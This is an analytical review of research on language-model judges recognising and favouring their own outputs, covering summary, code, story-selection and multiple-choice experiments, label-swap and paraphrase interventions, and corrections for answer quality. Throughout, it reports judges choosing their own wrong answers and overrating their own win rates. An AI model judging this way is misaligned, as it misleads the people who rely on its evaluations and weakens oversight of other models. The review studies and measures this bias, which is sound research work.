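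Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one of them its own. In one prompt it had to pick the summary it had written, and in another the one it preferred. The score is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair, so 0.5 is chance. In a second version, the model saw one summary at a time and either said whether it had written the summary (yes or no) or rated it from 1 to 5.

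GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by humans and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. The other two models did little better than chance.

| | Recognition, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, XSUM | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.672 | 0.747 | 0.705 | 0.912 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.481 | 0.582 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.505 |

The models could most easily tell their own summaries from human-written ones, which were the only ones Llama 2 could tell from its own. All three models did worse when shown one summary at a time, and GPT-4 nearly always answered that it had not written the summary, even when it had. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues judged these differences too small to justify GPT-4's preference for its own summaries.

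To find out whether recognition drives preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, using 500 of the articles, and tested them on the other 500. The paper reports that both models reached over 90% accuracy. GPT-3.5's recognition score rose from 0.535 to 0.896 on XSUM and, in a separate run, from 0.481 to 0.959 on CNN. Its preference for its own summaries rose by almost the same amount, to 0.898 and 0.970. The effects of training on one dataset also carried over to the other. When the researchers plotted recognition against preference for all the trained versions, the points lay close to a straight line.

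Llama 2's results are less convincing. After training on 500 articles, its best recognition score was 0.793, and some of its published figures are inconsistent with each other. For example, a version trained to answer "1" every time has a recognition score of 0.949 on CNN, even though its choice changed in 97.6% of pairs when the order was reversed. When the choice changes, one of the two probabilities is below 0.5, so the average for that pair can't exceed 0.75. The linear relation is therefore best judged on GPT-3.5 alone.

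### Did recognition cause the preference?

Recognition and preference could rise together because training changed something else that affects both. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues also trained the models on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. Recognition and preference followed the same linear relation in these models, which the researchers take as evidence that the relation isn't a side effect of training for recognition.

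The control tasks can also count against the theory. After GPT-3.5 had learnt to pick the longer CNN summary, it scored 0.169 on recognition and 0.188 on preference. After the vowel task, it scored 0.176 and 0.171. Neither task mentioned authorship or quality, yet both scores fell far below chance. Probably the model had learnt to pick the longer summary, its own was usually the shorter one, and it kept picking the longer one whatever the question was. Training a model to pick its own summaries could carry over to the preference question in the same way, without recognition playing any part.

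Causation might also run the other way, with models recognising their own summaries because those summaries are better. If training for recognition had improved a model's writing, judges should prefer the trained model's summaries to the original model's. They slightly preferred the original's, giving the trained model an average score of 0.46, so better writing probably doesn't explain why recognition improved. But an untrained model may still answer "which did you write?" by choosing the summary it prefers.

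In the most direct test, the researchers named the source after each summary, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the two names swapped. On XSUM, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's preference for its own summary from 0.73 to 0.32, and GPT-3.5's from 0.61 to 0.46, so both models favoured the other summary when it carried their name. On CNN, the swap barely affected GPT-4 (0.94 to 0.89) or GPT-3.5 (0.46 to 0.40). It made almost no difference to Llama 2 on either dataset.

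The recognition theory doesn't easily explain the CNN result, in which GPT-4 still strongly preferred its own highlights when a label attributed them to somebody else. Something in the text must have influenced GPT-4 more than the label did. The XSUM result is ambiguous because the labels named particular models, so a judge could have favoured "GPT-4" for its reputation rather than because the name was its own.

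Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence and give several reasons for caution. Further control tasks could rule out more rival explanations but never all of them, and the researchers thought full proof would need tools for examining a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. Their training experiments also concern a model's general ability to recognise its own text, so they can't show that a model prefers a particular summary because it recognised that one. Finally, some apparent rival explanations, such as wordiness or low perplexity, may be part of recognition itself, because a model could use them to identify its own text.

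### How often current models recognise their own text

Later tests have mostly found less recognition than the 73.5% for GPT-4. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts and chose the author of each from a list of the ten models. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, while guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, four of the models often associated good writing with these families.

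The models also answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had written each text. Average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones, both below the 90% a model would get by always saying no. However, a model can score below this baseline and still have some ability to recognise its own text. For example, a model that claimed 70% of its own texts and only 20% of everyone else's would have an accuracy of 79%. The naming test avoids this problem but requires models to identify themselves by name, and GPT-5 once rejected "gpt-5" as an option on the grounds that it was unreleased.

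A fairer measure gives equal weight to a model's own texts and everyone else's:

balanced accuracy = ½ × ( share of its own texts it claims + share of other texts it disclaims )

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested whether five models could recognise their own Python programs on three benchmarks. They measured balanced accuracy, on which a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Scores were between 49% and 58% in all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-5 never claimed a program as its own in 1,668 attempts. Grok 4 Fast had the highest score, but it claimed 72% of the other models' programs as well as 89% of its own.

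Some models seemed to do much better when they had two programs to compare. GPT-5 identified its own program 81.9% of the time when the other was by Grok 4 Fast, but always picking the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which writes short programs, identified its own only 29% to 31% of the time, well below chance. Across fourteen such pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own program was the longer one.

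Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, documentation and type annotations from the programs and replaced local variable names with generic ones, without changing the programs' behaviour. GPT-5's 81.9% fell to 45.2%. The study's one clear case of self-preference also disappeared. Claude Haiku 4.5 had chosen its own program over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of the original pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Haiku's in 63.4%. After the clean-up, the two judges chose Haiku's program about equally often (47.8% and 48.9%). Haiku also favoured documented programs when judging two other models, so a preference for documentation probably explains much of its self-preference.

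A simple classifier trained on examples could still tell GPT-5's cleaned-up programs from Grok's in 93.9% of pairs. Models may also distinguish their own text internally. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while reading, separate its own text from other text even when the model's answer about a single text doesn't reflect the difference. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found a similar separation between a model's own text and human text, and controlling for length and formatting changed the accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Neither finding shows that a judge uses this information in its verdicts.

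### Recognition or a preference for good text?

The conflicting results partly reflect differences in the tests. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) compared several test formats using 21 models and 250 prompts, from summaries to code. Models recognised their own text more accurately when shown two texts than when shown one, and much more accurately when the other author was a weaker model. In the standard two-text test, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judge's Chatbot Arena rating exceeded the other author's. When the other author was stronger, accuracy could fall below chance. This pattern would be expected if models claim whichever text seems better.

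To allow for this, St. Amand and colleagues used regression to estimate how accurate each model would be against an author of equal rank.

| | Two texts | One text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| Average of all configurations | 59.9% | 54.0% |

Some models therefore appear to recognise their own text, at least when they can compare it with another. But equal rank with human voters doesn't mean that a judge model finds the two texts equally good. A model could prefer its own text for its style, then identify the text as its own because it prefers it. In the two-text tests, differences in how often models preferred their own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they recognised it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), a study of rewording that hides authorship,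 also found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference in cases of harmful self-preference, where the other answer is objectively better. Such correlations can't show whether recognition leads to preference or the reverse.

St. Amand and colleagues tested whether recognition leads models to favour text by training them to claim another model's text. They first trained three models to recognise their own text and had them rank answers from many models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. After the training most similar to judging, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions. They then trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen's text as its own, and it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim the text of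 the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

This is better evidence for causation than the summary experiments, because when the model began to claim a different author's text as its own, its preference shifted to that author too. It still has the weakness that the length task exposed, since a model that has learnt to choose Qwen's style when asked about authorship may also choose it when asked about quality. The experiment shows that the two judgments are closely connected after training, but not how much recognition contributes to the preferences of ordinary models.

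### Familiar text as a clue to authorship

Predictability and recognition may not be separate explanations. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. G. then had it write summaries in character and asked it, back in its usual role as an assistant, whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate.

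Across 22 characters, the more uncertain the assistant was about each next token compared with the character that had written the summary, the less likely it was to claim it had written the summary itself (a correlation of −0.81). A model may therefore use familiarity as a clue to authorship. But familiarity can't be the only clue, because the model correctly denied writing memorised passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, even though it found them extremely predictable. The samples were small, with about 30 summaries for each character.

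If models recognise their own text partly by its predictability, then controlling for perplexity also removes some of the effect of recognition. Wataoka and colleagues found that, for most of their open judges, authorship made little further difference once perplexity was equal. Recognition could still have played a role if the judges recognised their own text by its perplexity.

All these tests may also miss one form of recognition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes tell intended from unintended outputs by checking the text against their own earlier internal activity. A model would need to be in the conversation where it wrote the text to make this check, and recognition tests usually present the text in a new one.

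### Judging choices instead of prose

One way to separate authorship from style is to have models judge something they chose but didn't write. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Each model selected the 20 it considered most useful for a single story and did this 30 times, for 300 selections in total. The models never wrote the stories, so the selections contained none of their own wording. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

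All ten models then scored every selection three times, without knowing which model had made it. They rated originality, coherence, dimensionality (how well the elements depended on one another) and tellability (whether the story seemed worth telling) from 1 to 7. Some judges scored their own selections much higher than the rest, including Kimi K2.6 (by 1.09 points) and GPT-5.5 (by 0.86). Others scored their own lower, including Grok 4.3 (by 0.67). But nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores, so Kimi may have rated them highly because they were good.

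Chae and colleagues separated these possibilities with a model of the form

score = baseline + judge's leniency + selecting model's quality + quality of this selection + b × own

where "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The number b is the self-preference that remains when some judges are more generous than others and some models choose better than others. With all ten judges, b was 0.181 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Chae and colleagues left those two out because they gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. A judge like that can seem to favour itself merely by failing to mark down its own weak selections.

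The result depends heavily on that exclusion, so Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let b differ between them. They found no significant self-preference on average, but b varied substantially, so some judges may favour their own selections while others undervalue them.

### The effect of a label

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues added labels. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one made by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally when the source was hidden. The judge then scored each selection separately, sometimes labelled as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. No label named a particular model, so a model's reputation could not explain a preference, whereas it could with the GPT-4 label on XSUM.

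| Who made the selection | Average score, labelled as the judge's own | Average score, labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.43 points, whereas the true source made almost no difference. The effect was largest for dimensionality, at 0.57 points, about a third of the standard deviation of those scores. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their earlier scores without labels, six judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Only the increase was reliable for Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only the decrease for GPT-5.5.

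Labelling text as the model's own doesn't raise every kind of score. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The overall effect was smaller than for the story selections, even though the scale was longer.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that a model can also favour the AI system it is told it is, even when that is false. They asked models to match good and bad words with the names of AI systems. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" in 98% of its answers. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where the model wasn't told what it was, the figure was 53%. Telling it that it was ChatGPT raised this to 94%, and telling it that it was Gemini lowered it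 to 0.2%. Telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, so mentioning the name can't by itself explain the result. The preference didn't depend on recognising any text, although matching words with names is very different from judging an answer.

Chae and colleagues think their results count against the familiarity explanation, because judges should have found their own typical selections familiar but didn't favour them on average. This argument is weak if familiarity is measured by perplexity. Every selection used sentences from the same list, in shuffled order, and the researchers didn't measure how predictable each one was to each judge. Their first experiment largely removed familiar wording, so it can't show how judges respond to it. It does suggest that, in a new conversation, judges give little advantage to their own earlier choices if they don't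 know who made them.

The label effect matters more in a dispute with a user, because the conversation format already marks "Venice is farther north" as the model's own sentence, and the model doesn't need to recognise its style. A model that fails every recognition test could therefore still favour an answer for being its own. The size of this effect in a dispute is uncertain, because these experiments compared a judge's own work with another language model's, and a model may treat a human user's answer quite differently.

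## Familiar style or shared belief: judging two conflicting answers

Even when an answer is unlabelled, a judge may favour its wording or its conclusion. If a model prefers "Venice is farther north" in a fresh conversation, it may be favouring the phrasing, or it may still judge Venice to be farther north. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs questions with known answers and pairs of answers that disagree.

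In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (December 2025), Mahbub and Feng built such a test from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of roughly 4,200 words each. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) answered 2,086 questions, picking one of four options and giving a short reason. Each model then acted as a judge. It saw the passage, the question and two answers, one of them its own, and replied with the number of the one it judged correct.

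*Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025), a talk on the same research, shows one pair of conflicting answers. The question is how a ship in Alfred Coppel's story "The Starbusters" found its way through an alien cosmos. One answer is that the crew calculated the route, and it cites a character's astrogation and the crew's efforts to plot a course. The other answer is that they sighted alien stars, and its only support is that the text mentions this.

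### What the filters remove

Mahbub and Feng showed the judge every pair twice, once in each order, and discarded the verdict as ambiguous if it changed. They also discarded pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, since the answer key can't be used to rank those. In every remaining pair, the answers conflict and exactly one is correct.

Keeping only the questions that exactly one model gets right makes a judge's mistakes easy to identify, but it removes most easy questions. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, another gets 80, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 2, which leaves 26. The stronger model is right on 18 of those, so its win rate is only 69%, although its accuracy on all 100 questions is 90%.

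The rule about ambiguous verdicts removed more pairs for weaker judges, because they changed their verdicts more often. Each judge's results therefore come from a somewhat different set of questions. The rule also removed cases in which a judge had only a slight preference and the order of the answers changed its verdict, so the remaining preferences are probably firmer than those in an average comparison.

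### How much DeepSeek-V3 overrates itself

DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer over the other models' in 73% of the remaining pairs, but it won 66% according to the answer key. The stronger models generally overestimated their win rates, while the weaker ones underestimated theirs and often chose a competitor's answer when their own was right.

The gap of seven percentage points is a net figure, because every correct answer of its own that DeepSeek rejected lowers the 73%. If it never made that mistake, it chose its own answer in about 21% of the pairs where that answer was wrong (0.07/0.34). If it rejected 5% of its correct answers, that share rises to 30%. Its win rate of 73% is still far below the 100% that a judge would give itself by always choosing its own answer.

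Mahbub and Feng use the term "harmful cases" for pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong. All the larger models were much less accurate on these pairs. DeepSeek was a better judge than Scout overall, but in the harmful cases it was worse than both Llama 4 models. The questions that a strong model gets wrong may simply be harder to judge. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* used other models' wrong answers as a baseline, Scout's preference for its own wrong answers fell from 35.3% to 6.5%, and the two smallest judges no longer preferred their own.

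In a separate conversation, the judges also picked which of the two answers they had written. The correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference comes from 6,669 of these judgments in the harmful cases. Mahbub and Feng take it as support for the self-recognition hypothesis, but it is equally consistent with shared belief. A judge that cannot recognize its own style could still guess that it wrote the answer it agrees with, and it would then pick the same answer as both its own and the better one.

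### Replacing two words

In the first intervention, Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't one of the judges, replaced two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. It did not replace common function words or any word that appeared in the question. The chosen option and the argument stayed the same, so any change in the verdict should come from the wording.

The judges, especially the stronger ones, recognised their own answers less often after the change, and their accuracy in the harmful cases rose. Mahbub and Feng then repeated the test with four more judges. The recognition figures below cover all pairs, not only the harmful cases.

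| Judge | Accuracy in harmful cases | After replacement | Own answer recognised | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Two words were enough to improve accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some of the gain for the first three judges could be noise, because random changes in their judgments would raise a low accuracy towards 50%. Noise wouldn't explain GLM's gain, because its accuracy was already above 50%.

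The recognition figures are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Mistral identified its own answer only 8.3% of the time, yet it preferred its own wrong answer in 73% of harmful cases. Its preference for those answers therefore didn't come from an ability to tell which ones it had written.

A synonym can also make an answer slightly worse, and any judge would then like it less. To control for this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same pairs, before and after the replacement, to judges that had written neither answer. These judges changed their preferences much less than the judge that had written one of the answers did. Thirty human annotators also compared the two versions of 500 answers, with five people rating each, and showed no significant preference for either version.

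So the edit affects the judgments of the model that wrote the text more than those of other models. That rules out a large loss of quality as the explanation, but it doesn't establish that recognition is responsible. A model's reason consists mostly of words that it finds likely, and a synonym chosen by another model will usually be less likely. The original word had no such advantage for a third party. Familiar wording could therefore produce the same pattern even if no judge could tell which model wrote which text. Mahbub and Feng took the idea from detectors of machine-written text that look for jumps in perplexity after small edits, but they didn't report the judges' perplexities.

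A test on programming problems supports the same conclusion. A separate model rewrote the judges' own faulty programs in a different coding style without changing what they did. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its faulty programs with GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct ones, the restyling raised its accuracy from 22.7% to 54.5%, though it recognized its own code about as often as before (13.6% before, 14.3% after). Judging from the percentages, this comparison probably used only about 22 programs, and for Llama 3.1 70B the restyling made no difference against three of the six competitors.

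Reducing a judge's preference for its own answers also makes some of its correct verdicts wrong. When Mahbub and Feng included the pairs in which the judge had been right, the synonyms improved overall accuracy for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but reduced it by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

Wording can influence a model even when no fact is in dispute. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models produce their own versions of 2,245 human-written résumés. With controls for quality, the major models' bias towards their own versions over the human ones ranged from 67% to 82%. Results were mixed when models compared their own versions with another model's, and GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own. Much of the effect may therefore be a general preference for machine-polished prose.

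### Paraphrasing the competitor

If familiar style causes self-preference, giving both answers the same style should reduce it further. In the second intervention, the judge rewrote the competitor's answer in its own words, keeping the meaning. Contrary to what Mahbub and Feng expected, the judges became better at picking out their original answer and more likely to prefer it when it was wrong.

They argue that once the paraphrase removes the difference in style, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with, which they call shared belief. This explains why a preference would survive the paraphrase but not why it would grow, because the judge held the same belief beforehand. Suppose belief alone makes the judge favor its own wrong answer by odds of 2 to 1, and familiar wording multiplies those odds by 1.2. The judge would then choose its own answer 71% of the time. Paraphrasing the competing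 answer should cancel the effect of wording and lower that figure to 67%.

Since the preference rose, the paraphrase must have changed something else. The competitor's original wording may have helped it, for instance by being clearer. Or the judge may have done a poor job of paraphrasing an argument it disagreed with, dropping a detail that made it convincing. A weaker paraphrase would also explain the better recognition, since models tend to claim as their own whichever text they rate higher. The third-party comparison covered word-level edits but not the paraphrases. Mahbub and Feng also acknowledge that they didn't control for persuasiveness, tone or length.

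Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *Beyond the Surface* by having an outside model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. They measured bias as the win rate a judge gave itself minus the win rate a panel of other models gave it. In the attractive style, bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the raw Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. In the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 2.0 to 1.2 for the 72B version.

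The bias shrinks by 30% to 61% but doesn't disappear, as one would expect if style and content both contribute. The exact split is uncertain because the questions were open-ended, with no answer key, and the panel agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100. Still, rewriting both answers neutrally is a fairer test than having the judge paraphrase only one, and I would put more weight on the direction of its result.

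### Swapping the reasons

The third intervention put style and belief in direct conflict. The judge wrote a reason for the competitor's correct option, and the competitor wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The judge then chose between the option it had rejected, argued in its own words, and its original option, argued in the competitor's words.

The two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, became less accurate and stuck more often with their wrong option. The three stronger models moved towards the correct option when they had written the reason for it, although most verdicts stayed the same. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models are better at recognising their own writing and will sometimes favour it over their original choice.

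The quality of the arguments could produce the same split. A weak judge usually faces a stronger competitor, so the swap gives its wrong option a better argument. A strong judge usually faces a weaker competitor, so the swap gives the correct option the better argument. Both judges would then move in the direction that Mahbub and Feng observed, even if they ignored style and authorship. Showing the swapped pairs to third-party judges would help settle this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

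### Agreement without authorship

If shared belief matters, judges should also favour other models that tend to give the same answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers were more similar to their own. The correlation averaged 0.84, and a significant relation remained after controlling for accuracy. Models that agree may also write alike, so this result doesn't completely separate shared belief from familiar style.

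A judge can also favor an answer because of the kind of evidence it uses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The paper does not establish whether shared style or a preference for certain kinds of evidence is responsible. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, which would be unexpected if recognition were the main cause.

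Shared taste seems to matter less than shared belief about facts. In Chae and colleagues' study, judges didn't favour their own story selections on average. Those selections couldn't be true or false, so a judge had no mistake to repeat.

### Can a judge set its belief aside?

Mahbub and Feng argue that nobody can eliminate self-preference, because a judge's verdicts would then have to be independent of its beliefs about what is correct. They suggest aiming instead to stop judges from relying too much on those beliefs.

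Some harmful self-preference is unavoidable, but it need not be a bias. If a judge is 70% confident in each of its answers, is right 70% of the time and learns nothing from the competitor's reason, it should back its own answer every time. It will therefore choose its own answer in all of the harmful cases, the 30% it got wrong, even though its confidence isn't inflated. The rate of harmful self-preference counts repeated mistakes, and only some of them come from the judge giving its own answer extra weight.

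On some tasks, judges' verdicts can be separated from their beliefs. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told thirteen judges to grade answers by comparing them with a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A judge following the instructions should accept an answer that matches the wrong reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. When the replacement matched what a judge already believed, the drop nearly vanished, so the judges' beliefs caused it rather than the task's format.

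Instructions helped GPT-4o only a little. A more direct prompt reduced its drop on those questions from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of model judges, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

When a user objects, the model has no official reference answer, so it still has to judge what is true. GPT-5 followed a rule about what to count as correct, which is different from changing its belief about the answer.

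### Restating a user's correct answer

Suppose a model answers the question about the ship by choosing the calculated route, and a user correctly replies, "nah, they steered by stars they could see". Someone then restates the objection in the model's style, as "The ship was able to navigate the alien cosmos by sighting alien stars." Both versions make the same claim, so the model should rate them as equally credible.

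Suppose the passage and the objection together justify odds of 0.8 to 1 for the model's answer, the calculated route, and familiar wording multiplies those odds by 1.5. The odds become 1.2 to 1, so the model wrongly keeps its answer. After the restatement, both answers sound familiar, the odds return to 0.8 to 1, and the model switches. If the model's reading of the story instead gives odds of 2 to 1, familiar wording raises them to 3 to 1 and the restatement only brings them back to 2 to 1, so the model keeps the wrong answer either way. The user then needs to quote the story, because better phrasing won't help.

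Restating the objection without strengthening it is harder than this suggests. In the pair that Feng shows, the answer about the calculated route also cites events in the story. To copy that style fully, the restatement would have to cite something about the stars, which would add evidence as well as familiar wording. An experimenter could check for this by showing both versions of the objection to a model that wrote neither answer. If that model also rates the restatement as more convincing, the change has improved the argument and not just its style.

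## How much self-preference remains after fair controls

A fair estimate of self-preference has to exclude cases in which the model's answer deserved to win. It also has to account for the difficulty of the remaining questions, which the model got wrong.

### When a judge is right to prefer its own answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of questions with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven competitors, which ranged from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Judges could declare a tie. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and opposite verdicts counted as a tie.

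Models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code. They also preferred their own answers more often, usually correctly. When Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own answer from a pair with exactly one correct answer, it was right 97% of the time in mathematics, 84% on factual questions and 85% in code.

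Qwen did much worse when its own answer was the wrong one. It still picked that answer in 86% of such comparisons in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 30% and 48%, respectively. Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models are also more confident in their own responses when those responses are wrong.

Figures like 97% and 86% can both be true of one judge because a strong model gives few wrong answers. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs, each containing its own answer and one other, and exactly one of the two is correct. Its own answer is correct in 95 pairs, and it picks that answer in 90 of them. It also picks its own answer in 4 of the 5 pairs where that answer is wrong. Its self-preference is then justified in 90 of 94 cases, or 96%, even though it picks its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

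The 86% is less reliable than it looks. It is the average of seven percentages, one per competitor, and five of them are 100%. Some of these probably come from only a few problems, because Qwen seldom fails a problem that a weak competitor solves. The figure against GPT-4o was 53%. On factual questions, Qwen chose its own wrong answer every time against Llama 3.2 1B but only 21% of the time against GPT-4o. Qwen wrote the wrong answer in both cases, so authorship alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps the smaller model gives weak arguments even when it picks the right option.

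### Comparing judges with an outside panel

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so in *Beyond the Surface* a different group, Chen and colleagues, used a panel of three outside models instead (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). As in their rewriting experiment, bias is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. They took 500 prompts from each of three sources: general instructions, German sentences to translate into English, and questions that invite common misconceptions.

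Raw win rates are misleading without the panel's judgments for comparison. On the general instructions, Qwen 2.5 72B preferred its own responses to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's 54.5% of the time. If the panel is right, Qwen underrated its own responses. Qwen looks slightly biased toward itself only when compared with Llama, which preferred Qwen's responses 50.0% of the time.

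Larger models were less biased overall. When each was paired with Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model (0.5B) overestimated its win rate by 41.7 percentage points and the 14B model by only 2.1. This seems to contradict the finding that strong models defend their wrong answers more often. The two results measure different things, however, as a formula from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* makes clear:

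net bias = share of own answers that are worse × rate of picking them − share that are better × rate of rejecting them

In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the larger model has a much smaller net bias than the smaller one, although it more often chooses its own answer when that answer is worse.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 30% | 90% |
| Picks its own answer when that is worse | 50% | 80% |
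| Rejects its own answer when that is better | 45% | 5% |
| Net bias | +21.5 points | +3.5 points |

Net bias is the right figure for ranking models. The second row covers cases where a user correctly disputes an answer, and there the large model is harder to persuade.

The panel makes errors too. On the sample that human annotators also judged, it gave Llama 3.1 70B a win rate of 66% against the 8B version, while the annotators gave it 63%. Differences of two or three points are therefore hard to interpret, including those for models trained to reason at length before they answer. A version of Qwen 2.5 32B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 overestimated its win rate by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version, so reasoning training did not clearly reduce overestimation.

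Shared training data may reduce the bias. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same set of conversations, the two models overrated themselves by 2.1 and 1.1 points. The developers' own versions, which were trained separately, overrated themselves by 6.1 and 7.6 points. Training on the same data probably makes two models more alike in both style and judgement, so we can't tell from this result which of these accounts for the smaller bias.

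### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Even with a perfect answer key, a judge that backs its own wrong answer may have no bias towards itself. It got the question wrong, so it probably understands the subject poorly and would also misjudge a stranger's answer. The matched control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* measures how much of the apparent bias comes from this weakness. It works as follows:

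1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and a competitor got right. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
2. Find other models that also got the question wrong. Put each one's answer in place of the judge's, against the same correct answer, and record the judge's votes again.
3. Subtract the average from step 2 from the probability in step 1. The difference is the surplus that the judge gives its own answer.
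4. Repeat this for every such question and test whether the average surplus is above zero.

For open-ended tasks, an answer counts as wrong if outside models prefer the competitor's.

Suppose a judge model is asked which of Venice, Montreal, Boston and Rome is farthest north. It answers Venice, while a competitor correctly answers Montreal. When shown both answers, the judge picks its own with probability 0.62. Two other models also got the question wrong. One answered Venice, and the judge picks that model's answer over Montreal with probability 0.55. The other answered Boston, which the judge picks over Montreal with probability 0.31. The average for the other models is 0.43, so the surplus is 0.62 − 0.43 = 0.19. A study without this control would have reported self-preference of 62%, but at most 19 points of that can be due to the answer being the judge's own.

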